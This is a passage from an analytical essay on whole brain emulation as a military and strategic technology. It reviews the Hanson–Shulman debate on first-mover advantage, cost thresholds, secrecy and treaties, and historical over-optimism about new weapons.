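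This danger would be small at first. An early emulation needs tens of thousands of chips that exchange signals thousands of times a second, so a thief couldn't run it on hacked office computers scattered around the world. The thief would have to take over a whole AI data centre, and its owner would notice. After a 10,000-fold fall in cost, an emulation might fit on four chips, and a thief would have a huge number of suitable machines to attack.

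Computer security also affects whether researchers should publish their methods. Eckersley and Sandberg think openness makes emulation safer if the computers are secure, but may make it more dangerous if they aren't. They tentatively favour open research. A military programme would almost certainly be secret, so if they are right, it would lose the safety benefit of openness.

### Could the leader keep its lead?

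In November 2008, Hanson, Shulman and the economist James Miller argued about what would happen after the first emulation. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their blog posts.

Hanson thought an emulation costing more than any human wage, after allowing for its speed, would have little direct value, but the right to make a cheap one would be worth trillions of dollars. Once an attempt with a 1% chance of success cost less than a billion dollars, dozens of groups would try, and most would fail. The first group to succeed would try to make its emulation cheaper while checking that it stayed sane. News of even a very expensive success would attract enormous investment, and information would leak, so Hanson doubted the leader could be much more than a year ahead. At most, a leading country might dominate the world as Britain did after the Industrial Revolution.

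Shulman replied that emulations could do the research needed to improve emulations. He expressed this as an equation:

rate of progress = ds/dt = h × e(s)

Here s is the amount of research already done on emulation design, in researcher-years, h is the amount of hardware the project has, and e is the number of emulated researchers each unit of hardware can run. More research raises e, so the same hardware can run more researchers. With little hardware, the emulated researchers add hardly anything to the work of the human staff, but with a country's entire stock of servers they could produce an explosion of improvements.

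Shulman thought the government would take such a technology over from a private company, scan only people it trusted, and run millions of copies of them. It could then disarm its rivals before they caught up. Hanson compared this reasoning to a "crazy paranoid rant" and said that emulation was much like any other technology that lowers costs. He also pointed out that making money from emulations doesn't make a company better able than its competitors to lower their cost, since competitors can invest in research too. Shulman answered that the leader would get far more research for each dollar, because only the leader could hire emulations instead of people.

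Their disagreement matters much less while emulations are expensive. Suppose a project has 4,000 human staff, and the state gives it 1% of the world's AI computing, enough for ten emulations at 40,000 chips each. Running around the clock at human speed, they would do the work of about 42 people on 40-hour weeks, adding about 1% to the project's workforce. After a 400-fold fall in cost, the same spending would run 4,000 emulations, which would do the work of about 17,000 people. Shulman's feedback could become substantial only around then. In the posts he assumes that emulations already cost less than human researchers, so we can't conclude from his argument that a costly first emulation would give its owner a large lead.

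Hanson may also have been too optimistic about early savings. He thought simplifying the first emulation could easily reduce its cost by several orders of magnitude, because it would include far too much detail. That could be true of a model that tracked the brain's chemistry. But by today's estimates an emulation stores about 20 bytes per synapse, so cutting storage 100-fold would leave less than two bits for each. A cut that large would require dropping most of the synapses or finding a much better way to describe them.

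Shulman seems right about governments. The United States put atomic energy under government control in 1946, and a state that understood emulation would probably do something similar. On leaks, the nuclear record partly supports both Shulman and Hanson. Shulman and Armstrong, writing about a race to build advanced AI, note that the first five nuclear powers first tested bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964. The Soviet Union took four years to match the United States, even with extensive spying. A four-year lead is longer than Hanson expected but shorter than most of the times in the table.

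### Is a useless first emulation worth having?

In the scenario closest to an early military emulation, Miller imagined a group that spends $300 million renting off-peak computers for a thousand hours, just to prove that it has emulated a person. The emulation thinks ten times more slowly than a human. But because computers keep getting cheaper, everybody expects emulations to transform society one day, and governments spend trillions of dollars to get there first. The American and Chinese militaries would both prefer to go slowly and make emulations safe, but each would be better off taking risks to win.

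At today's prices, Miller's thousand hours would cost about $80 million. Many governments could afford that, so hardware is no longer the obstacle to a demonstration.

States have reacted strongly to demonstrations before. In 1957 the Soviet satellite Sputnik did little but transmit a radio signal, but its launch showed that Soviet rockets could reach the United States. Within a year the Americans had created NASA and the military research agency now called DARPA. Enrico Fermi's first nuclear reactor, in 1942, produced about half a watt and could not have harmed an enemy, but it proved that people could control a chain reaction, which was necessary for making plutonium for bombs.

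A demonstration is valuable if it changes someone's decision. Suppose cheap emulations would be worth $500 billion to a state, and a programme to develop them would cost $100 billion. If the state thinks the programme has a 10% chance of success, its expected value is $500 billion × 0.1 − $100 billion, a loss of $50 billion. If a working emulation raises that chance to 60%, the expected value rises to $200 billion. In this example, the first emulation would be worth a lot even if it never did any useful work.

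But if the demonstration is public, rivals learn the same lesson with little effort, and they benefit from the same fall in computer prices. They would still lack the leader's scans and its knowledge of the update rules, unless they stole them. A sensible state would therefore probably hide its first emulation, though it might reveal one to impress its allies or attract money.

A rival that learned of the emulation could try to steal it, start its own programme or hire the leader's scientists. It could also sabotage the leader's laboratory or try to stop the leader from buying chips. Hanson mentions in passing that a leader might hire assassins to slow its competitors, and the competitors could do the same.

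The rival might prefer a treaty. In the 2008 debate, Shulman said he would rather have treaties backed by inspections than have to trust the leading developer. Shulman and Armstrong warn that AI treaties would be hard to enforce, because AI research needs only skilled people and computers, and inspectors would have to monitor both throughout a country. Early emulation would be easier to inspect because it needs thousands of microscopes for the scan and a very large computer for each emulation. This advantage would disappear as emulations became cheaper, so the best time to agree on limits would be while emulations were still of little use.

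### Would militaries expect too much?

Militaries might well overrate a first emulation. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* (Lin, 2026) describes many similar mistakes. The US Navy spent about $500 million over 15 years on rail guns, which fire projectiles electromagnetically, before cancelling the programme in 2021. The barrels wore out quickly, and the guns needed more electricity than ships could easily supply. A former Air Force secretary suggested that a laser carried by an airliner might rank with the atomic bomb, but the Pentagon mothballed it in 2011. The Strategic Defense Initiative, Ronald Reagan's missile defence programme, cost tens of billions of dollars and never led to a deployed weapon.

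Lin argues that officials underestimate delays because they imagine everything will go well, and that programme managers have to sound optimistic to protect their budgets. Lin also blames the American military's "can-do" culture, which makes doubts look like disloyalty. Lin suggests that an animated video of a new weapon may persuade officials more easily than a paper on its pros and cons. A video like that of Eon's virtual fly could easily do the same for emulations.

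Another common mistake is the "fallacy of the last move", the belief that a new weapon will give a lasting advantage because the enemy won't respond. In the early 1970s the United States put several warheads on each missile, and its defence secretary called this the last frontier of American advantage in strategic nuclear weapons. The Soviets soon did the same with bigger missiles that could carry more warheads. Both sides ended up less safe, because each could now destroy the other's land-based missiles with only a fraction of its own. A state that announced an emulation programme could likewise prompt its rivals to start their own, leaving all of them less safe.

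Lin chose examples to illustrate excessive optimism, so they don't show how often new military technologies fail. He also gives examples of excessive pessimism, such as GPS. Government auditors criticised the system in 1977 because its future users had not established a need for it, and portable receivers still weighed eight kilograms in the 1991 Gulf War. The American military now worries about depending on GPS too much. Lin cites Amara's Law, which holds that people tend to overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run.

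If computing is the last required technology to mature, a military might spend billions on a few slow emulations, get disappointing results and cancel the programme a decade before emulations became cheap. If neuroscience is the last to mature, officials might ignore the field after years of broken promises, just before it succeeded. Lin recommends independent technical reviews and spending that rises only as a programme meets its milestones. A sensible milestone would be an emulated mouse shown to remember what the original mouse had learned.

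### Four thresholds

Emulations would probably become more important in stages. The estimates below assume that the first emulation is sane enough to work and that, if computing is the last of the required technologies to arrive, the emulation costs $80,000 an hour to run. They use the earlier table's rows for costs that halve every one to three years.

| Threshold | If computing arrives last | If neuroscience arrives last |
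|---|---|---|
| First useful job | Almost immediately, but only for rare tasks | Almost immediately |
| Cheaper than a human expert | 9 to 26 years | Anywhere from immediately to several years |
| Enough capacity to alter a rival's plans | Roughly 10 to 40 years | Perhaps months to several years |
| Decisive advantage | Very unlikely | Possible, but still unlikely |

An emulation of a particular person could be useful almost as soon as it worked, for example by revealing where that person had hidden something. One such success could matter a great deal in a crisis without changing the balance of power between two states.

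Emulations would become useful for ordinary work if they cost less than a human expert, at least where no AI system could do the work. But cheaper chips alone wouldn't help emulations compete with AI, because AI runs on the same chips. The price gap would narrow only if emulation software improved or AI models needed more computing power.

A rival would have to change its military plans once emulations added substantially to what a state could do. If the cost of emulations fell 400-fold, 1% of today's AI computing could run the equivalent of the workforce of a large weapons laboratory. If it fell 10,000-fold, the same computing could do the work of about 420,000 people. Emulations could become a strategic asset somewhere between these points, if they did work that people and AI could not. Rivals might respond much earlier, as they did to Sputnik, but at first they would change their research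 budgets because of what they expected emulations to become.

A decisive advantage would require much more. Shulman and Armstrong argue that a lead of a few months in AI could be enough if AI made research so fast that rivals fell many generations of technology behind. The same could happen with emulations if thousands or millions of them started work at once, in secret, and were much better at research than the AI systems everyone else had. If computing is the last of the required technologies to arrive, the leader would have to stay ahead for a decade or more while emulations became cheap. A lead of one to four years would be gone long before then, and the leader's rivals would still have nuclear weapons.
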